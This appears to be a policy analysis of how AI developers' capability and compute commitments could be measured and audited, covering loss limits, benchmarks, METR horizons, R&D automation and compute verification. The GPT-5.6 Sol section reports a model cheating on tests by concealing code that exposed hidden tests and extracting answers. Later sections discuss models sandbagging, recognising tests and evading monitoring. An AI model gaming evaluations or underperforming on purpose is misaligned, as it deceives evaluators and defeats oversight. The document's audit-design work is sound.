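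Kaplan would combine several measures instead of using a single threshold. Developers would use benchmarks of finished models, such as the ECI, and test directly whether a model can evade monitoring. They would track how much AI is speeding up their research and admit outside auditors permanently. They would also wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. Together these measures cover much more of what makes a model dangerous, but each needs its own definitions and tests. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their headlines suggest, since Pachocki also wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements".

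### What a developer could promise

Developers could promise now to publish loss. thezvi argues that figures which can't be compared between companies are still worth having, because how one company's models change over time matters most at first. Each developer could choose a fixed test text, report loss per byte on it for every model it pretrains, and let an auditor repeat the measurement. The auditor would also have to search the training data for the test text and confirm that the company hadn't tested an unfinished copy of the model.

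A developer could also promise not to pretrain a model below a certain loss on its own test. OpenAI, for example, could adopt a limit of 0.70 on its internal code without waiting for other developers. Developers can usually predict the final loss of a large run from smaller ones, so the company would know beforehand if it was likely to cross the limit, and an auditor could check the measurements during training. Cotra has called loss a natural basis for limits in many pacing schemes, and it suits this kind of limit best. The promise would not cover reinforcement learning on models the company already has, so after the rise from GPT-4o to o3, nobody should accept it as a promise to hold capability steady.

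Loss is also useful for deciding when to examine a model more closely. A developer could agree to run additional safety tests on any model whose loss is at least 0.03 below that of its predecessor. A false alarm would mean a few weeks of unneeded testing, so an imperfect measure is much more acceptable for this rule than for a ban. The rule would still miss a model like o3, so the developer would need another trigger for large amounts of reinforcement learning.

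A common limit for several developers is much harder. They would need to use the same test text, agree on its mix of code, prose and other material, and have an outside body keep the text secret from all of them. Limiting each company to the same percentage reduction on its own test wouldn't avoid the problem. Suppose two companies both start with a loss of 0.80, but the lowest possible loss is 0.20 on one company's text and 0.60 on the other's. If each gets halfway to its minimum in a year, the first company's loss falls by 38% and the second's by 13%. Under a shared limit of 15% a year, only the first would be in breach, although both made the same progress toward their minimum.

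## Benchmarks, task lengths and measures of AI-driven research

Pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, although o3 was far more capable. Tests of the finished model can detect such a gain because they are run after both pretraining and reinforcement learning. But careful testers can get very different scores from the same model, depending on how long they let it think, which tools they give it and what they do if it cheats.

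### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

No single benchmark suits both GPT-3 and today's models. Epoch AI's index (the ECI) gets around this by giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assuming that the two are related roughly like this:

> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

The number s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. Epoch AI looks for the capabilities, difficulties and values of s that best reproduce all the real scores at once. It can therefore place a model that has taken only some of the tests. With s at 0.1, three invented models would score as follows:

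| Capability | Benchmark of difficulty 120 | Benchmark of difficulty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 88% | 27% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

The two strongest models score almost the same on the easier benchmark. The index combined 37 benchmarks when Todd described it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so doing well on one of them can't raise a model's index score much.

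The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and a ten-point gain at the top need not matter as much as one lower down. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, which covers about six months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If Google had promised to stay below 155, nobody could have said with confidence whether it had kept that promise.

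The uncertainty is greatest for the newest models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, summarises the limits that Anthropic acknowledges in its own version of the index. Most benchmarks are too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, so its score depends on the few that are not, and other reasonable selections of benchmarks would raise or lower its score. OpenAI also keeps an internal version, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Epoch AI's figure of 14 covers a longer period, so the two are compatible. But a promise to keep to "the current rate" would allow OpenAI different amounts of progress depending on which figure was used.

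### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in human working time. METR combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range of difficulty, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. One set has 66 small steps from software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

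METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, which was to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, took them about eight hours, according to Understanding AI. METR then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

> success rate = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^k)

The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 8 hours and a k of 1 would complete 80% of 2-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its developer could truthfully report a horizon of 8 hours at 50% success or 2 hours at 80%.

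The tasks used to measure horizons are mostly software problems with a clear goal and a score that a program can calculate. Much of a programmer's work has neither, so an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model could replace a programmer for a day. It also doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours. The estimates are rough too. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the top of the range is more than four times the bottom.

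### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some tasks, Sol's early submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

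| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure seems fair, because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the work. But it might have been able to do the work honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gives the least believable number, although someone worried about what the model can achieve by any means might still want to see it.

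METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was probably right, but because the independent measurement had failed, METR had to rely in part on the developer's own figures. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so even a fixed scoring rule would not make two tests equivalent.

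### GPT-6 Astra and the software around it

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what information it keeps between turns.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. Testers can set how much the model reasons, and ARC Prize tried six settings with each harness. These are four of them:

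| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI used the 99.9% score in its launch announcement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, then compared this figure with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with 62.7%. OpenAI had already complained about the gap in July. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) were retained reasoning and condensed histories.

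Other companies' models seem to gain as much. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its harness, against 30.16% on the official test. The claim comes from the harness's own maker, but if it is even roughly right, the official score is a poor measure of what Opus 5 can do with good software around it.

ARC Prize now publishes both Standard-harness scores and scores for better-equipped models, because they have different uses. Standard-harness scores are better for comparing developers, since every developer's model gets the same harness. A limit on dangerous capability should use the better-equipped score, because anyone misusing the model would also equip it as well as they could.

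### What a capability commitment has to specify

Suppose a developer promises not to train a model "above a 24-hour time horizon" or "above 80% on ARC-AGI-3". On METR's usual rule Sol would be within the first limit, and on either alternative it would be in breach. Astra would be on both sides of the second. The developer would need to settle six choices in advance:

| Choice | Why it matters | What to write down |
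|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The invented model has a horizon of 8 hours at 50% and 2 hours at 80% | The rate, and whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the top of its range |
| Scoring of cheating | Sol's horizon was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | The rule, how testers look for cheating, and a duty to publish the results under the other rules |
| Tools | At maximum reasoning, Astra scored 62.7% or 98.6% | The harness, and whether the model may run code or search the web |
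| Budget | Every Standard run of Astra cost over $26,000, so a cap of $20,000 would have excluded them all | The most that testers may spend per task |
| Elicitation effort (the work testers do to get the best from a model) | Two settings tripled Sol's score | The reasoning setting, and how long testers may spend improving prompts |
| Checkpoint (the saved copy of the model) | Companies have stronger models in-house than on sale | Every model in internal use, with and without its safeguards |

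The last choice, which model to test and whether to leave its safeguards on, is the easiest to overlook. Anthropic's chart of December 4 includes three internal models, from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November one scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A limit that applied only to released models wouldn't have covered it. Safeguards matter because they can make a model refuse a task it can do. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one.

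### How much of the research AI does

A developer's models could also stay within all these limits while speeding up work on their successors. Anthropic created its R&D Automation Index to track this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index grades pieces of work on a scale by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above.

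Anthropic's own models assign the grades, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI rate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The line between AL3 and AL4 matters particularly because most of the work is near it. If 65% of the work is at AL3 and a different grader would move a fifth of that up to AL4, the headline figure rises from 26% to 39%.

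The share of the work that AI does also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be smaller if people have to check the results, or larger if AI does work that nobody had time for.

OpenAI measures how often its coding agents succeed at tasks that its researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses an AI classifier to judge each outcome and leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI's November update reports tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

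Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The effect could be large. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing model-serving code. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from one-fifth to three-fifths of the tasks, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers may equally delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide real progress.

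Usage is much easier to verify. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices in October, which an auditor could confirm from billing records. But spending can rise without research speeding up, and OpenAI more or less concedes this when it calls its easiest measures hard to interpret.

### When research has doubled its pace

Anthropic has also considered whether its models double the overall pace of progress. One way to find out is to estimate how much faster staff work, and then how much that speeds up progress. The speedup in progress is smaller, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for chips to run the experiment.

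Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double the pace of AI progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would take about ten times the gain Anthropic observed, or about 40-fold if that gain was the fourfold one in the title. The post's own guess is that progress would double if staff did the same work about five times as fast, and its reading of the AI Futures Project's model puts the figure at about eight. A fourfold gain could therefore be just short of what is needed or only a tenth of it. Staff who report their productivity may also mean something different by the term than it means in these models.

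The other way is to compare how fast a capability index rises before and after some date, but the result depends heavily on the date chosen. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when AI was doing very little AI research. A developer that had committed to a 2022 baseline would have come close to reporting a twofold acceleration for reasons that had nothing to do with automation.

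The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are counted. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate for Anthropic rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when the latest internal models are included, and METR's range is 1.3 to 3. A threshold of 2 falls inside that range, so whether it has been met depends on whether the commitment uses the best estimate or the upper end.

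Most definitions of this kind require the acceleration to be "sustained", which makes statistical sense because a brief acceleration is hard to distinguish from measurement error. If the normal rate is 14 points a year and the rate doubles, the index will be only 3.5 points higher than expected after three months, which is less than the uncertainty in Gemini 3 Pro's score alone. After a year the difference would be 14 points and hard to mistake, but by then the developer would have made two years' progress in one. Detecting the acceleration earlier means accepting some false alarms.

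### Naam's objection to benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Using OpenAI's and Google's own data, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

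Part of the gap exists because METR times programmers who are skilled but new to the problem, and a specialist might finish up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this but points out that it leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

His choice of an 80% success rate also matters more than he acknowledges. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably between two and three hours. METR's usual rule gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. The figures are for different models and the comparison is rough, but the gap is about fivefold, not 33-fold. Agents at OpenAI seem to fail fairly often even on short tasks, perhaps because real instructions are unclear or something in the system is broken. An 80% threshold is very sensitive to such failures. The gap could be widening partly because researchers now delegate harder tasks.

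A 33-fold gap is also only about five doublings. Naam uses a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points, so models gaining 14 points a year would close the gap in less than two years. He responds that real-work horizons are growing much more slowly. This claim is the most important part of his case, and it rests on a few months of data from one company.

Agents that are reliable only on short tasks can still speed up research if staff run many of them at once, and METR finds faster progress at Anthropic. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of that faster progress. I think Naam is right that nobody should treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over unattended. A limit on the horizon would still restrain a developer, but calling it a limit on automated research would be wrong.

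### What an outside rerun can catch

ARC Prize gave Astra scores of 99.9% and 62.7%. OpenAI had good reason to quote the higher score at launch, but would have had good reason to quote the lower one if it had promised to stay below 80%. A developer under a limit could also keep its score down by giving its model little time to think, making few attempts at each task, or no longer improving the prompts once the score looked safely below the limit.

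An assessor who repeats the test with the developer's settings will get the same low score. To catch under-testing, the assessor needs the right to change the settings and enough money to rerun the test, since one set of Astra runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000. Selective reporting is easier to deal with if the developer must register its tests beforehand and disclose every result.

Developers can also use training to raise or lower a model's score. A company that wants a high score can train the model on similar tasks, which an assessor can detect by testing it on tasks the company has never seen. To get a low score, a company can leave a skill out of training or teach the model to fail. New tasks won't reveal this, because the model will do badly on them too. An assessor who is allowed to train the model briefly on similar problems is more likely to detect it, since a skill that returns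 after a handful of examples was probably already there.

The model may also recognise the test without any help from the developer. METR saw Sol reason about the environment it was being tested in. A model that deliberately underperforms will do so again in a rerun, unless the assessor can make the test look like ordinary work. METR could read Sol's unedited reasoning, which helps as long as models write their reasoning down. METR doubts that tests before release can ever show whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

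Outsiders can't rerun the measures of research automation, because these are based on the company's own work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's case in its February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence. However, Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor the Automation Index. The evaluators could draw 400 pieces of work at random and have people grade them without seeing the model's grades. If the true share at AL4 is 26%, the sample's estimate would usually be within about four percentage points of it.

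## Checking reported compute against independent records

Evaluators can regrade a sample of Anthropic's research work, but they have to draw that sample from Anthropic's own records. Compute is easier to check because other companies hold records of it too. A manufacturer sold the chips, a cloud provider may have rented them out, and a power company supplied the electricity.

An auditor needs to know whether the chips a developer reported did the work described, and whether the developer also used unreported chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats these as separate problems, with one chapter on locating AI chips and another on confirming that known chips aren't doing a large training run. A developer's logs can help an auditor check the declared chips, but they can't show that the developer has no others.

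### The balance of chips and hours

For the declared chips, the developer has to account for every hour:

> number of chips × hours in the period = hours of logged work + idle hours

Suppose a developer has 500,000 H100s and reports on their use over two weeks, or 336 hours. The chips provide 168 million chip-hours in that time. The logs show 150 million chip-hours of work, and the developer reports 12 million idle chip-hours. That leaves 6 million chip-hours, or 3.6% of the total, unexplained.

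The gap might have an innocent cause, such as a batch of chips that arrived halfway through the period. But 6 million hours equals nearly 18,000 chips running for the whole two weeks, which at 40% utilisation could do 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If every report had the same gap, the missing hours would be enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP within six months. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less compute than that.

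Reported compute will match independent records only if the developer logs everything, including crashed runs and abandoned experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also recommends counting all the compute a developer uses on a project. An auditor who left out failed experiments, as the EU's rule allows, would find a gap even when the developer had reported honestly.

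Idle time is the easiest term to abuse, because the developer could close the gap by reporting 18 million idle hours instead of 12 million. Power meters on individual racks (cabinets of chips) would help, since an idle rack draws far less power than one training a model. A single meter for the whole site is much less useful. If a busy chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and an idle one uses 0.4, then 6 million busy hours reported as idle would put the site's electricity use less than 3% above what the report implied. Ordinary differences between jobs could easily hide so small a difference.

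### What outside records can establish

| Record | What it helps to check | How precise it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | The number of chips | Exact if the seller opens its invoices, but rough if outsiders work from its revenue |
| Cloud contracts and bills | Chips and hours rented | Usually exact for the hours the developer paid for, which may include hours when the chips did nothing |
| Electricity | Whether the chips ran | A meter is accurate to about 1%, but a chip's power use varies much more than that from job to job |
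| Satellite images | Whether a large site exists, and its rough power capacity | Good for finding buildings, but poor for counting chips or identifying who uses them |
| Company accounts | Spending on chips and cloud services | Financial auditors check the totals, but the price of a chip-hour varies |

Most of the error comes from converting other quantities, such as power or spending, into compute. A site that draws 100 megawatts could run about 71,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. With newer chips that need 2 kilowatts each and do 2.5 times the work, it could run 50,000, equivalent to 125,000 H100s. An outsider who knew the power but not the type of chip could therefore be wrong by 75%. Similarly, $3 billion of cloud spending buys 1.5 billion H100-hours at $2 an hour but only 1 billion at $3.

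Outsiders' chip counts also mix different kinds of evidence. State of AI's *Compute Index* draws on company filings, press releases and a public ranking of supercomputers. It lists 5,080 chips that one operator, Datasection, is installing in Japan and another 14,696 that the company has announced for Sydney and Bangkok. Datasection's total could be almost 20,000 or zero, depending on whether the count includes chips that aren't running yet. The index gives only a minimum for another company, WhiteFiber, which hasn't disclosed how many chips of the relevant type it has in total. South Korea's government bought 2,040 chips that the technology company Kakao operates, so a list of owners would differ from a list of operators. Epoch AI's list of users also requires estimating how each cloud provider divides its chips among its customers.

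The resulting uncertainty can be large. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies got more than a third of their compute by renting chips remotely. By November it had built a new model, and its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at about a fifth. Some of the drop may be real, but an estimate that changes this much in seven months can't show whether a company is 5% over a limit. Public evidence is still enough to catch a very large lie, such as a developer reporting half the chips it uses.

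Hidden chips are a harder problem because the auditor doesn't know which site to visit. The auditor could start with every chip that manufacturers have sold and subtract those that buyers can account for. But if the total is 10 million H100-equivalents, give or take 10%, the margin of error is a million, twice the whole stock of the developer in the example. Matching serial numbers from factories to data centres would be far more precise, but the manufacturers and their customers would all have to cooperate.

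The US government has begun to require some of this information for another purpose. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to limit Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries. As ChinaTalk explains, suppliers need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. If a data centre won't answer questions about its customers, the government treats it as a possible violator.

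A cluster of 760 H100s is small. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, it would do about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for a single model. A rule with a similar limit could therefore reveal most of the rented clusters that matter for a commitment between developers. But the Commerce rule doesn't yet cover data centres in the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce it.

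Finished models can also provide clues about the chips used to train them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The laboratories could have got those chips only by renting or smuggling them. Such evidence might justify an inspection, but it is little help in estimating how many chips a company has.

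### Sampling the jobs

After accounting for the hours, an auditor still has to check what the jobs were for. No one could read millions of entries, so the auditor would examine a random sample, like the 30 or so projects in Dean and Larsen's disclosure. To weight the sample by compute, the auditor could list every GPU-hour the developer reported as non-capability work, pick hours at random, and examine the job each hour belonged to. A job of a million hours is then 10,000 times as likely to be picked as a job of 100 hours.

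Let f be the share of these hours that the developer has misclassified, and n the number of hours the auditor picks. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a correctly classified job, so:

> chance of picking at least one misclassified job = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The auditor also has to recognise the job as misclassified when it comes up. If they recognise only half of such jobs, the effective value of f is halved:

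| Misclassified share | Auditor recognises | 30 picks | 60 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Every case | 79% | 95% |
| 5% | Half of cases | 53% | 78% |
| 2% | Every case | 45% | 70% |
| 2% | Half of cases | 26% | 45% |

Repeated audits would improve these odds. Checking 30 picks from a report every two weeks gives 780 picks a year. Even if the developer misclassified only 0.5% of the hours and the auditor recognised half of the cases, the chance of catching at least one that year would be about 86%. This assumes that the auditor's chance of recognising each case is independent of the others. In practice, a description that misled the auditor in January will probably mislead them again in March, unless they can read the code and transcripts or bring in someone with different expertise.

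Finding one misclassified job doesn't show how much work is misclassified. If an auditor finds 3 misclassified jobs in a sample of 60, the best estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, 73% of compute goes to non-capability work and 20% to capability work. If 14% of the non-capability work were misclassified, the true capability share would be about 30%. Sampling is therefore better at showing that a report contains errors than at correcting its totals.

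It also cannot find work that the developer never logged, so finding that sixty jobs were correctly classified provides no evidence about a data centre missing from the report.

### Auditing a company that is trying to evade a cap

Lifland argues that almost every form of pacing short of switching off the chips requires verifying how a company allocates its compute. To check Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for capability research, for example, an auditor has to confirm that none of the company's chips ran the model for that purpose, which means knowing what all of them were doing. A promise to monitor every AI agent has the same problem, because the company could switch off the monitoring on chips the auditor can't see.

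This is convincing for promises about what happens inside a company. Some other commitments can be checked with much less information. Anyone can see whether a developer has released a model to the public, and an auditor can check a reported pretraining loss with the model and the test text. An auditor can check even the 14-day promise without a full set of percentages, but must account for all the chips.

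Percentages may also provide too little evidence. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that totals such as the split between training and inference would not expose secret AI development. He wants evidence of each job. He is designing for an agreement between hostile states, where an auditor can't assume that the logs are honest.

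A cap also gives a developer a reason to cheat. A developer gains little by falsifying a disclosure that has no consequences, but under a 15% cap, extra capability research would be valuable because rivals were doing less of it. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when developers have this incentive.

A company can evade such an audit in three broad ways: leaving compute out of its logs, having capability research done on someone else's compute, or describing capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen are most worried about the last two, because staff under pressure to meet a target can gradually start doing either without anyone intending to deceive. They therefore want companies' statements about outside compute to cover misclassification too. They also warn that executives could lie, or that a group of employees could conspire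 without the leadership's knowledge.

They argue that with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. The figure is their estimate for a proposed system, not a measured error rate.

Sampling alone could plausibly get misclassification down to that level. If an auditor would recognise every misclassified job and finds none in a sample of 49, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below 6%. If they would recognise only half, they need to find none in a sample of 99 to reach the same conclusion. The sample size therefore depends on the auditor's recognition rate, which a developer could test by planting mislabelled jobs in a trial audit and counting how many the auditor finds.

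Unreported compute is a greater threat to the 6%. The auditor would need to know the number of chips to within a few percent, and public estimates are nowhere near that accurate, so the auditor would need site visits, invoices and meter readings. Checking external compute requires cooperation from cloud providers and rival developers, because the evidence is in their customer records. The errors also add up, so allowing 2% for each form of evasion uses the whole 6%. A company that wants to cheat will also use whichever route the auditor checks least well, rather than spread its cheating evenly.

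How serious a 6% error would be depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6% of a developer's total compute, a developer that reported 15% for capability research might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. If it means 6% of the capability compute, the true share would be only about 16%. Even with the larger error, an audit could confirm a deep cut, such as from 66% to about 15%, but not a cut from 66% to 60%.

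### Checks in and around the hardware

Much of the research on hardware-based checks builds on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a Google DeepMind language model). In the scheme it proposes, chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on. The developer would keep the data, code and saved copies from each training run, and an inspector would rerun parts of the training to check whether it produced weights with those fingerprints. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that a developer couldn't secretly set some aside.

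The scheme relies on a large training run occupying many chips. The sampling formula applies here too. If a forbidden run used 10,000 of a country's million chips, inspecting 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run.

Later proposals combine several kinds of evidence, so that a cheater has to defeat all of them at once. They add devices on network cables, physical sensors, inspectors and protection for whistleblowers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) explains that states care about verification because an agreement may be politically feasible only if each side can tell whether the other is complying.

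Cankaya describes one such system in some detail:

1. A simple device called a network tap copies the data passing between AI servers.
2. The tap calculates a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hash, and the data centre's operator keeps the data.
3. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to load the matching data into an isolated computer on the site, and altered data would no longer match.
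4. That computer reruns the work and releases only an answer that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the job was training or inference.

In Cankaya's draft design, confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. Separate devices repeat the important calculations and compare the results, so the system doesn't depend on a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya wants to build it from existing components within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. He invites specialists to find mistakes in the draft.

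Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. If that loss is ten times the gain, any chance above 10% is enough. But a random memory error can also produce a mismatched hash, and if a cheater could explain away half of all mismatches as malfunctions, the chance of detection would have to be above 20%. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, with more disclosure at each step until they know the cause.

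Some of the technology is already on the market. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips support confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is processing it and can produce a signed record of the software the chip loaded. In August 2026, OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, announced TRACE, an open standard for these records that it developed with AMD, Intel and others. A common format would make it easier for one auditor to check several developers. But such a record is only as trustworthy as the chip that produced it, and it can't reveal chips that produce no records.

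Cankaya doesn't expect hostile governments to trust commercial chipmakers with this job. That distrust is a weaker objection to a commitment among American developers, who already rely on the same few suppliers.

FlashProve is a prototype that relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic built it with several outside collaborators to prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. Each reply can then be checked with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that those weights generated it without revealing them. Checking a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds.

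Producing the proof takes much more compute. Each GPU works about 72 times more slowly than when serving ordinary replies, and about 94 times more slowly at the heaviest load the team tested. Proving every reply is therefore impractical, but random checks could keep the added compute acceptable, provided the developer couldn't predict which replies the auditor would choose. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the compute used for serving customers, and proving one in 10,000 would add 0.7%.

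FlashProve could show that a developer is serving the model that outsiders evaluated. It doesn't prove how many chips the developer has or how it uses the chips that aren't serving that model. Anthropic warns that the paper, the formally proved protocol and the running code may not match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

People disagree about how soon such tools could support an agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or in the near future. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, concludes that the tools aren't ready. He thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let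 the data centres reopen. He says he isn't an expert and relied heavily on AI for his research, but Cankaya's unfinished design supports his conclusion.

Much of the disagreement is about how much trust the parties start with. If a developer opens its invoices, meters and logs to an auditor, the auditor can check its compute now with ordinary methods, but proving to a hostile government what every chip did is still a research problem. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a red team, a group that tries to break the systems, with control over its own test plan and a duty to publish failures. Amodo works in this field and would benefit from more investment in it, but independent attempts to defeat an audit would also be the most useful test of the 6% estimate.

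Stronger checks can make secrecy harder to protect. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares the problem to the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Earthquake sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Inspections would also have created opportunities for spying. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

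Compute records are sensitive for similar reasons. A rival could use power readings from each rack to work out when a developer started a large training run and how long it lasted. An auditor needs those readings to check the balance, but rivals may need only the totals and the size of any unexplained gap.

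## What outside assessors may see and publish, and how checking can deepen by stages

Much of the other evidence an assessor might want is as sensitive as power readings. The developer and the assessor therefore have to agree, before work starts, on what the assessor may see and how much of it the public may read afterwards. In 2026 the most limited terms gave an assessor remote access to one model for ten working days, while the most generous provided a laptop and office space inside the company.

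Staged verification begins with what outsiders can check now and deepens on a set schedule or after specified events. A developer that won't open its training logs in January may still agree to open them in July, or earlier if one of its published figures turns out to be wrong.

### Five stages of access

| Stage | False statements it can expose | False statements it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed self-report | Those that contradict public facts or the developer's earlier reports | Any figure that only the developer can check |
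| Inspection of documents | Public claims that the internal documents don't support | Claims based on errors or gaps in the internal documents |
| Rerun of tests on a supplied model | Scores that nobody else can reproduce | Claims about other models, or about what happens inside the company |
| Access to internal data and staff | Figures based on a favourable selection of models, months or jobs | Claims that depend on withheld records, or on what happens after the assessor leaves |
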